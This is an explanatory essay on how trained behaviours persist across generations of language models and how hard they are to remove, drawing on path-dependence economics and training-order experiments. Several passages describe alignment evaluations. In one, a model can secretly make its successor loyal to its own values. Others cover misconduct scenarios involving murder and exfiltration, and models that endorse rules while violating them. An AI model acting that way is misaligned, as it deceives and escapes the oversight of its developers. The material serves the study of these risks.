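# How changes persist across generations of AI models, and how hard they are to remove

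## How one AI model passes changes on to the next

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers often build a new model partly out of older ones. They copy weights, train on text that earlier models wrote, and reuse the datasets, reward signals, settings and code that make up a training recipe. Models connected in any of these ways form a lineage, and each model in it is one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "lineage" more narrowly, for a chain in which each model writes the training data of the next.

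A change that a developer makes to one model can pass to later models that nobody meant to change. The later models inherit a trait, which is a measurable tendency in behaviour, such as a preference, a kind of misconduct, or a verbal habit like the fondness for creature words that OpenAI's models acquired. For example, suppose a developer trains Model A with a reward that gives extra credit for long answers, and Model A learns to pad its answers. The developer then builds Model B and wants it to be concise.

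### The stages of training

Pretraining starts from an initialization, usually random weights, and teaches the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant.

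Midtraining continues the pretraining task on a smaller and more selective body of text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its models. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and then training on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training.

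Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, it generates several answers to the same prompt, a checker or judge scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. These answers are called rollouts, and developers often keep them as data.

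An answer's advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer. The Olmo team computes it as the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group: A = r − r̄. The invented reward would be quality plus a small bonus λ for each of the answer's L tokens. If the answers in a group are equal in quality, each one's advantage is λ(L − L̄), so every update favours answers that are longer than average. The average rises as the model's answers lengthen, but later updates still favour the longer answers.

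*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, explains that each training stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. The time needed to undo a change therefore depends on how early it was made. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training. A developer who finds a fault in the post-training reward has to repeat days of work, while a fault in the pretraining text may mean repeating all 56 days.

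### Copied weights

The most direct way to pass changes on is to start the new model from the old one's weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial example from Upstage, a Korean developer. Its new model has 250 billion weights and a different internal design from its predecessor, so most of the old weights no longer fitted. Upstage copied the 5.69 billion that did, about 2.3% of the new model, and set the rest at random. The copied parts include the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and a component that processes every token. In a controlled test on a slightly smaller model, starting with copied weights reached a given training loss after 12.6 billion tokens, compared with 21.5 billion when starting with only random weights.

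That test measured speed of learning rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show whether so small a share of the weights could carry a habit such as padding, especially through the roughly 12 trillion tokens of training that followed. A full copy of the weights is more likely to carry one. The Olmo team started their Instruct model, meant for short and direct replies, from the fine-tuned weights of their Think model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In a trial on the 7-billion-parameter version, this raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Developers therefore have good reason to keep copying weights, even between models with opposite aims.

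If a reward taught Model A to pad its answers and Model B starts from Model A's final weights, Model B also pads from its first training step, and only later training can change that. To undo the inheritance itself, the developer must go back to a checkpoint from before that reward was introduced and repeat all the training since. This is possible only if the developer has such a checkpoint. The K2 team published 380 checkpoints from the training of six models.

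It also requires somebody to notice in time. In one K2-Horizon run, the training loss jumped from about 0.9 to above 9 within 40 steps, and the team stopped the run three steps later. Padding can leave the training loss unchanged, and a developer may discover it only after several more models have started from the same weights.

### Distillation from a teacher

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, so a trait can pass to the student even when no weights are copied. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a post-training process based on distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first trained separate experts for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained one unified model with the experts as teachers.

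The student writes its own text, and training compares the probabilities that student and teacher assign to the next token v. The quantity to minimise is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_student(v) · log [ p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) ],

summed over the possible tokens. The student pays heavily wherever it favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

A model ends its answer by producing a special stop token. After its training, Model A gives that token a low probability until its answer is long. A student trained to match Model A's probabilities is penalized for making the stop token likely earlier, so it learns to write long answers too. This can happen without anyone selecting long answers, and even if the student's starting weights don't favor them. Experiments have found that a student can acquire a teacher's traits even when the teacher's outputs never mention them.

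To undo a change that came this way, the developer must discard the teacher and all of the student's weights from the distillation onward, but can keep the base model if it is clean. Where there are several teachers, as at DeepSeek, replacing the faulty one may be enough, but the joint training has to run again. For their largest model, the K2 team instead merged the experts' weights directly, which takes a few minutes. Replacing one bad expert takes less work there, although the round of fine-tuning after the merge would need repeating.

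### Synthetic data from earlier models

Much of the text in a modern training run comes from other models. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples. They used QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to generate missing answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, and DeepSeek R1 to answer chat and safety prompts. Fine-tuning on another model's answers is also distillation in a broad sense, but here the teacher's outputs are saved in a file that anyone can reuse years later, without access to the teacher or knowledge of how its developer trained it.

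Responses written by another model can pass on more than correct answers. The Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) therefore filtered out responses that mentioned other developers, that repeated themselves excessively, or whose reasoning contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. For preference training, the team took chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a small one. The large model wrote longer answers, so training on these pairs rewarded length as well as quality. To reduce this effect, the team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn portions of the data.

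Synthetic text is also used in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens, including 800 billion for mathematics problems solved by Qwen3-32B and 424 billion for problems solved by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The K2 team left most of this material unchecked, arguing that an error such as 2+2=5 is one wrong token among thousands of useful ones. That argument is reasonable for isolated mistakes but weaker for style, because a long-winded manner affects the whole document and is consistent across documents.

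In the invented case, the developer publishes a dataset of Model A's answers, and a second company uses it to fine-tune its own model. To undo the change, both companies must discard the dataset, or find and shorten the padded answers in it, and then retrain any models trained on it. Padding is at least visible in the text, so a filter can catch it. Neither company can correct or recall copies of the dataset that others have already downloaded.

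### Reused recipes

Finally, a developer who reuses a training recipe will tend to produce the same trait again, even without the old weights or text.

The Allen Institute's models show how a training recipe can pass on both a fault and its repair. The fine-tuning described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows Tülu 3, the institute's earlier post-training recipe. The data for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models held 939,104 prompts. The team then noticed that synthetic instructions mentioning a date cutoff were associated with invented cutoff dates and replies that opened with "As an AI language model...". They removed those instructions from the data for the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models, which held 866,138 prompts. For Olmo 3, the institute extended the OLMo 2 data, reused safety prompts from Tülu 3, and again filtered out responses that mentioned date cutoffs.

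Recipes also persist by default. DeepSeek kept V3's configuration for predicting several tokens ahead unchanged in V4, and its description of V4's architecture refers readers to V3 for any detail it leaves out. This is sensible engineering, but a setting can survive for several generations without anyone reconsidering it.

Training can favor long answers even when the code doesn't explicitly reward length. The Olmo team uses Qwen3 32B to judge open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning, and observes that such judges tend to favor longer responses. Bias can also arise if the training code divides the penalty for a bad answer by its length, because each token of a long bad answer is then penalized less than each token of a short one. The team avoids this by averaging over all the tokens in a batch.

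Suppose Model B starts from random weights and clean text, but its developer copies the old reward code. Model B will pad its answers just as Model A did. This route is the easiest to close, because someone only has to delete a piece of code. Deleting it keeps future models from learning the habit this way, but it doesn't fix finished models or close the other three routes. The habit will still return if the developer starts the next model from Model A's weights or fine-tunes it on Model A's answers.

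### What developers publish about reuse

Undoing a change passed on by any of these routes requires a record of what went into which model, and outsiders seldom have one. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the public documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining. Under one requirement, developers must state which models the new one derives from and by what method, or state that it derives from none. Only 17 of the 41 releases met it. Among releases that offer weights but little access to data and code, 8 of 27 did.

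Documentation does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within the same model families and found that the documentation score fell in 11 and rose in six. Even Olmo 3, one of the best-documented models in the sample, lost the credit that OLMo 2 had received for stating its dependencies.

A failed requirement in the audit means that the documents fell short of a strict standard, not that the developer hid something. The audit also leaves out post-training, where developers do much of their distillation and fine-tuning, and it covers only models with public weights. It is even harder to establish how much the makers of closed models reuse old material. Even an accurate description may be of little use for tracing a trait. For example, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, attributes the new synthetic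 text in its pretraining data to "stronger open-source models" and SKT's own models.

### Persistence, growth, suppression and removal

People who ask whether a change "lasts" may have any of four questions in mind, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

A trait persists if it still appears in later generations. The retention factor is the share of the trait's strength that survives from one generation to the next, and wash-out is the trait's fading during training aimed at something else. For example, if Model A's answers run 200 words too long and the retention factor is one half, the next three generations' answers will run 100, 50 and 25 words too long.

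The trait can still grow across generations when each handover halves it. If the reward stays in the recipe and adds another 200 words each time, the excess goes from 200 to 300 to 350 and levels off near 400. Without that repeated addition, the excess would grow only if the retention factor were above one.

A trait is suppressed when it no longer shows but can easily return. For example, the developer of Model B could add "answer briefly" to its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The padding might stop immediately, then return as soon as someone deletes that line.

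Removal also requires that the trait be no easier to restore than in a model that never had it. Looking at outputs cannot establish this. Vo and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference down ten generations. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in the test, but their measured internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the preference on every prompt.

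A fairer test of removal compares the repaired Model B with a similar model that has no history of the reward. The developer trains both on the same small set of long answers and counts how many examples each needs before it starts to pad its answers. If Model B needs fewer, the repair had only suppressed the habit.

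## What theories of path dependence predict

A trait that enters a lineage may fade, last or grow, depending on what happens at each handover from one model to the next. Economists in the 1980s asked a similar question about why some technologies stay in use long after the reasons for adopting them have gone. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David called a sequence of changes path-dependent if early events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

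### The QWERTY keyboard

David's example was QWERTY, the order of the letters on a typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal bars carrying the letters would jam less often. Mechanics at the arms maker Remington brought the layout close to its final form in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without these bars did not need the layout. Some of them used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words.

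Touch typing emerged in the late 1880s and was based on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to three features of the market. Machines and skills had to match, so a typewriter was worth more to an employer if many typists knew its layout (technical interrelatedness). Each typist who learned QWERTY made QWERTY machines cheaper to use, which gave the next typist a reason to learn it too (economies of scale). Relearning was expensive for typists (quasi-irreversible investment), whereas manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so the machines changed to suit the typists.

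AI developers face a similar imbalance. Editing a system prompt takes very little time or money, while repeating pretraining can take weeks. If David's account also applies to AI development, a developer who finds an inherited fault will usually work around it by adjusting the late stages and leave the early ones alone. Developers would then suppress faults more often than they remove them.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

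The economist Brian Arthur had already built a mathematical model of this kind of competition. He circulated it as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Under increasing returns, each adoption makes that technology more attractive to later adopters.

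Suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 6, that people who prefer B have the opposite values, and that each adopter of a technology adds one point to its value for later adopters. While the two are close, everyone follows their natural preference, and A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. Once A leads by five, even those who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing. On average, one technology locks in after 25 adoptions. If A leads by three, it has an 80% chance of winning.

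The subsidy needed to change the result therefore depends heavily on timing. A small one can be enough while the two technologies are close. A hundred adoptions after A has locked in, B would need a subsidy of more than 101 points to attract even an adopter who naturally prefers B.

Lock-in does not happen if each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when building more dams uses up the good sites. The technology that is behind then gains adopters, and the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. The market also splits evenly when adoption has no effect on value. Arthur notes that lock-in can fail under increasing returns too, because the benefits of experience may run out before either technology dominates the market. He leaves open how much of the actual economy the model describes.

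### When a lasting choice counts as a failure

David concluded that the typewriter industry had settled on "the wrong system". Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that such conclusions run together three different claims:

- First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. It may do no harm at all.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
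- Third-degree path dependence means that the loss is remediable: people have, or once had, a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, and did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count a loss as a failure only if it is remediable. A developer that picks one of two equally good answer formats and keeps it for ten generations shows first-degree path dependence. If a reward for longer answers makes them worse, and no available test could have revealed this, the path dependence is second-degree. It is third-degree if the developer skipped an easy test that would have exposed the problem, or if retraining now would be worth the expense and nobody does it. By this standard, a mildly annoying habit that would take 56 days of training to remove may not count as a failure, however long it lasts.

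The main theoretical example that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute is Arthur's, in which technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B improves faster. If every user's payoff depends on the final number of users, B is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. People who look only at their immediate payoff all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who knew the figures would foresee B's advantage and choose it, and that if nobody knew them, the loss would not be remediable. For a remediable lock-in to occur, somebody must know that B is better but fail to profit from this, as they could by buying the rights to B and subsidising its early users. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is rare.

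They also point to video recorders. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975, and RCA brought the rival VHS format to American shops in the summer of 1977. VHS cassettes were larger and recorded for longer. Buyers cared about the longer recording time, and VHS overtook Beta despite starting two years later. By mid-1979 it was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

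The keyboard story is disputed. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later ran experimental markets to test whether participants would stay with an inferior product. They found no instance of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

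This evidence weakens the claim that markets often stay with bad products, but not the claim that early choices have lasting effects, which Liebowitz and Margolis accept. Their standard also makes failures rare partly by definition, because they include the cost of getting everyone to agree on a change in the cost of the remedy.

Their argument gives some reason to expect AI developers to fix faults in their own models. A company that owns its training recipe and loses customers over padded answers can fix the fault and has a reason to. The argument is weaker where one company fine-tunes on another's published dataset, since the company that suffers from a fault may not know where it came from. Most of the releases that Islam and Zaman audited lacked a proper statement of what they were derived from, and without such records nobody understands the source of a loss that could have been remedied.

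### The Pólya urn

A simple random process shows how much an early event can matter. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

If the urn holds N balls and a share s of them are red, drawing a red ball raises the red share by (1 − s)/(N + 1). On the first draw, N is 2 and s is 1/2, so a red ball raises the share by 1/6, to 2/3, and a black ball lowers it to 1/3. From the hundredth draw on, the urn holds at least 101 balls, and each draw moves the share by less than 0.01.

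The share of red balls therefore settles down, but it can do so at any value from 0 to 100%. After two draws the urn holds one, two or three red balls out of four, each with probability 1/3. In general, after n draws every number of red balls from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely. If the first draw is red, red has a 75% chance of ending in the majority. Once the urn holds 60 red and 40 black balls, the final red share has about a 95% chance of being within ten percentage points of 60%.

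The urn can stand for a pool of training data to which each generation adds padded and concise answers in the proportions it found there. Early additions would strongly affect the final mixture, but both styles could persist. A complete takeover requires stronger reinforcement. For example, if a colour's chance of being drawn depends on the square of its number of balls, one colour eventually accounts for nearly all of them. David compared this kind of urn to the keyboard market.

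Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the order of draws from the urn doesn't matter once the totals are known. Drawing red, red, black leaves the urn with the same contents as drawing black, red, red. The first draw matters more than the hundredth only because it changes the odds of all the draws in between. If a data pool worked like this, a developer could forecast its future from its present contents, without knowing how they had accumulated.

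Page then changes the rule so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. The first draw still moves the share by 1/6, but in the long run the share returns to one half. An early event can therefore affect the next several outcomes without changing where the process ends. A lineage would behave this way if its developers corrected padding more strongly as the padding got worse.

Page also points to a theorem that limits when a starting point can have a permanent effect. If a process has a finite number of states, its rules of change stay the same, and any state can eventually lead to any other, then the long-run frequency of each state doesn't depend on where the process started. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of acquiring the padding habit if its predecessor lacked it, and a 20% chance of losing it if its predecessor had it. In the long run a third of the models will pad their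 answers, whether or not the first one did. The first model can have a permanent effect only if these probabilities change or later models can no longer switch back.

### A trait multiplied by a retention factor

The retention factor gives a simple model of a lineage. Let x be the strength of a trait in one generation, r the retention factor and d a fresh dose that each new generation receives. The strength in the next generation is

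x_next = r·x + d.

If no generation adds to the effect, its strength after g generations is the original strength times r to the power g. The table starts from answers that are 200 words too long. Its last column shows the result if every generation adds another 10 words, perhaps because a few old padded answers remain in the data.

| Retention factor r | Excess after five generations, no fresh dose | Time to halve or double | Long-run excess with 10 fresh words per generation |
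|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 words | halves in 1 generation | 20 words |
| 0.9 | 118 words | halves in 6.6 generations | 100 words |
| 0.95 | 155 words | halves in 13.5 generations | 200 words |
| 1 | 200 words | stays the same | rises by 10 words each generation |
| 1.1 | 322 words | doubles in 7.3 generations | rises faster and faster until something limits it |

When r is below one, the excess settles at x = d/(1 − r), where the amount lost at each handover equals the fresh dose. This level does not depend on the starting strength. The original change eventually fades, and its total effect over all generations is finite, which matters for how much weight an early decision deserves. But if r is 0.95, a dose of 10 words at each handover, a twentieth of the original excess, is enough to maintain the full 200 words. A developer who sees a trait persist at a steady level should therefore look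 for a source that is still active, because the original cause may no longer contribute anything.

When r is close to one, small changes in r have a large effect on the long-run level. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the level, and a single handover may not be enough to tell those two values apart. Longer chains, such as the ten generations that Vo and colleagues trained, allow a better estimate of r.

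With a constant r below one the lineage cannot lock in, but r may depend on how strong the trait is. It could rise if developers used models from the same lineage as judges, and those judges came to prefer long answers once they wrote long answers themselves. Suppose r is 0.8 while the excess is below 100 words and 1.2 above that, up to a ceiling of 400 words. An initial excess of 90 words then shrinks to 72, 58 and on toward zero, while an initial excess of 110 grows to 132, 158 and on toward 400. A difference of 20 words in the first model decides the outcome, much as a small lead does in Arthur's market.

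### Path dependence within one training run

AI researchers use the term "path dependence" for a different question. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process. The question is whether training runs that differ in these details still produce models that behave in much the same way.

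If path dependence is high, the circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular computations) that form early in training survive to the end and influence what forms later. This may happen because a circuit that already handles part of a task removes the errors from which the network would have learned another solution. Tests halfway through training would then be a good guide to the finished model. If path dependence is low, later and more general circuits replace the early ones, and a developer may learn little about the finished model from a reassuring test at the halfway point.

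Hebbar and Hubinger do not commit to either view. They divide the issue into eight questions, including how much repeated training runs differ, whether the effects of early interventions last and whether early circuits survive. They suspect that the answers are correlated but offer no proof.

Researchers discussing the post raised mixed evidence. One commenter described a small network with two layers, 500 neurons wide. Penalizing large weights for only the first 100 or so steps of training produced a different boundary between the classes than never penalizing them, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, gave evidence against path dependence. He noted that language models of many sizes form induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, at around the same point in training.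 Robert Kirk argued that the degree of path dependence probably varies from one training process to another, and Hubinger agreed. If so, a developer may be able to choose a process with more or less of it.

Dependence between successive models is separate from path dependence within a training run. If a run always produces the same behavior for a given dataset and reward, whatever weights it starts from, then copied weights could not carry padding into the next model. Reused data and rewards would carry it very reliably, because every run on them would produce a model that pads. If the early steps of a run instead decide its outcome, copied weights could have a large effect, but a developer could still break the connection to the old model by starting from random weights with clean data and a new reward. Evidence that what a model learns early survives within one run therefore bears mainly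 on inheritance through weights.

### What lock-in requires

An early choice can determine how a lineage of models turns out if later models reuse something that carries that choice forward, the choice reinforces itself, and switching to an alternative is difficult.

Reuse alone can at most make a trait persist. A setting that developers copy unchanged from one recipe to the next has a retention factor of exactly one, but nothing restores it once somebody changes it. If a trait is just as strong in models that share no weights, data or reward code with the lineage, inheritance is a poor explanation for it. A common source is more likely, such as the human text that all developers train on.

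Path dependence can arise even when no option reinforces itself directly. Page describes an urn with two pairs of colours, in which drawing a colour raises the chances of its partner but not its own. The early draws still affect the final mixture. Long answers and judges that favour long answers could reinforce each other in the same way. Self-reinforcement also does not guarantee path dependence, since an option that reinforces itself much more strongly than its rivals will win from any start.

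Researchers can test for reinforcement by starting several lineages with different amounts of a trait and treating them alike afterwards. If the lineages converge on the same level, the early differences did not lock anything in. A retention factor below one at every strength of the trait would also be evidence against lock-in. Lineages that stay apart or move further apart would support lock-in, provided the experiment runs for enough generations to rule out slow fading.

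Costly switching is the easiest condition to overestimate, since developers may keep a trait only because they like it or have not noticed it. The condition is not met if a short round of training can remove the trait, rather than just suppress it, without much harm to the model's other abilities. It is also not met if developers keep a clean checkpoint and can afford to return to it, which is one reason to keep that option open. A lineage that drops an established trait as soon as something better appears would resemble the market for video recorders more than David's account of the keyboard.

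## Experiments on training order: whether early lessons survive later ones

A trait can pass to a new model through copied weights only if it survives the training that follows. To test this, researchers train models that differ only in an early stage, then give them identical later training. Any difference that remains at the end came through the weights, apart from random variation between runs.

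Most of these experiments follow one model through its stages of training rather than a chain of models. The results are still relevant to chains, because a developer who starts Model B from Model A's weights is in effect adding another stage to Model A's training. But each experiment covers only one or two such added stages.

### Text about AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model later behaves as an assistant. The team trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text followed by about 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received ordinary data, and another received ordinary data with most of the text about AI removed. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles,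 textbook chapters and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AIs misbehave in one model's documents and behave well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model must design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action. About a third of the questions had no matching synthetic documents, so they tested whether the effect extends beyond situations covered in training.

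| Pretraining data | Misalignment rate, questions with matching documents | Misalignment rate, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These are the rates before post-training. The team then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. On the questions with matching documents, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with extra text about well-behaved AI now had a misalignment rate of 9%, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, a retention factor of about 0.7 for one round of post-training, although the added system prompt makes the comparison rough.

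The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions covered behaviours such as deception and power-seeking. The experiment therefore measures how much the effects of early training fade when later training targets other behaviours. Post-training that targeted the tested behaviours might have closed more of the gap. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning, which the leading developers use heavily.

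The model with extra text about misbehaving AI had the highest misalignment rate before post-training, but afterwards its rate was lower than that of the model with ordinary data, with or without the system prompt. This doesn't fit a simple account in which early effects persist. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that more examples of a bad behaviour early in training make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If they are right, a developer who finds harmful text in the pretraining data can't assume that it made the finished model worse.

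Chance is another possible explanation. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the team trained only one model per condition. Their error bars show how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt, not how much they would vary if the team repeated the training.

The team also tried adding the documents only near the end of base training. When they put the documents about well-behaved AI into the last 1% of training, the misalignment rate after post-training was only two percentage points higher than when they had spread about ten times as many synthetic tokens throughout. Adding the documents about misbehaving AI late could leave a lasting increase in misalignment, although spreading them throughout had not. The experiment is good evidence that a tendency in the base model can survive post-training, but it gives little reason to think that the tendency has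 to form early.

### When later training contradicts the early lesson

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training does bear on the early lesson. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which never mentions price and favours qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crew.

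The team midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. Another copy received text about clerks who maximise profit. Both copies then went through the same general instruction training and the same 8,192 examples of the task. In every example, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In tests where the two motives conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time, so the midtraining had determined what each model learned from the same examples.

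The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk acted against the midtrained motive. The first model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the second maximised profit in only 46%. In ordinary conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

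The effect of midtraining also depended on the method of later training. In a smaller model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model when the later stage was supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous cases. When the team instead used reinforcement learning on that task, without letting the model write out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheap crew.

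Early lessons lasted better on points that later training didn't cover. The team midtrained models on all seven of the charter's clauses but included only five in the later training examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model without the charter midtraining. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

The early lesson may have been less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so the only later examples that could distinguish them contradicted the midtraining. Those examples also had the same form as the test. Still, 164 examples are very few compared with 190 million tokens, and a developer could easily include that many in a dataset by accident. Most of the results come from a single training run per condition.

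The review by Baines and colleagues describes other research on midtraining as mixed. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about a constitution for the model improved its behaviour, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained the model to reason. Cho and colleagues found that midtraining helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist active pressure. Conflict with later training may account for some of this disagreement, though it is a less obvious explanation for the OpenAI result because learning to reason need not contradict the earlier documents.

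### The wash-out test

Researchers can measure fading directly by training a behaviour into a model and then continuing with harmless, unrelated data. If m is the rate of the behaviour, the share of the change that this further training undoes is

share lost = (m_now − m_trained) / (m_original − m_trained).

If the share lost is zero, the behaviour has fully survived, and if it is one, the model is back where it started. The retention factor for that stretch of training is one minus the share lost.

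de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran this test on two versions of the model Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues had trained both to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to act in its own interest. One version had only supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The other first had midtraining on documents about the philosophy. The measure was the average rate of misconduct in two kinds of scenario, murder and exfiltration (smuggling information out).

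For the unrelated data, de la Fuente and Conmy used generic instructions with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. At the worst point, the version with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of the improvement (a retention factor of 0.12), and the midtrained version had lost 39% (0.61). The earlier training had also lowered both models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but those scores recovered during this stage, so a developer who tracked only such scores would have thought the models were getting better.

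These figures come from one run per version. The midtrained version also had more training on the philosophy in total, so it may have kept more of the behaviour because of the amount of training rather than when it happened. A fairer comparison would give the other version a similar amount of extra training at the later stage.

Another of their experiments isolated the effect of timing. They took the model's own answers to generic instructions and either mixed them into the training on the philosophy or added them afterwards. Mixing them in from the start preserved both the GPQA score and the new behaviour, while adding them afterwards restored the score but eroded the behaviour. The same kind of data can therefore preserve or weaken a trait, depending on when the model is trained on it.

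### Early text against recent text

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested timing more directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently* by changing the last text a model sees before post-training. They made six copies of a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, taken after about 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens from a single source. One copy received web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

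All six copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the web copy and the safety copy scored within about a point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. They then went through DPO on pairs that rewarded helpfulness, which tends to make a model refuse less. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. In a round of reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

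Two models that behave alike can still respond differently to further training. If a developer uses test scores to choose the starting point for the next generation, that generation could inherit a difference the tests didn't detect.

Lu and colleagues then trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in the same amounts but in opposite orders. The refusal rate later fell by an average of 21 points over three benchmarks when the safety text came last, and by 36 points when it came first. The copy that received safety text first behaved much like those that had never received any, so another 500 million tokens of web text had been enough to remove most of the protection. These comparisons rest on three runs each, which makes them more reliable than most of the others described here.

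The protection also shrank as the model's earlier training grew longer. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points at a checkpoint after 49 billion tokens, and by about half a point after 4 trillion. At 504 billion tokens the estimate was 3.0 points, but it varied by more than that between runs. The protection apparently depended on the size of the final portion relative to all the training before it. Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining are about 1.7% of its pretraining, which is above the 1% at which Lu and colleagues saw their clearest effect. But midtraining data is usually a mixture, so any one kind of text in it makes up a smaller share.

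The safety copy also refused more harmless requests than the web copy. It had kept a general tendency to refuse but had not become better at recognising harm.

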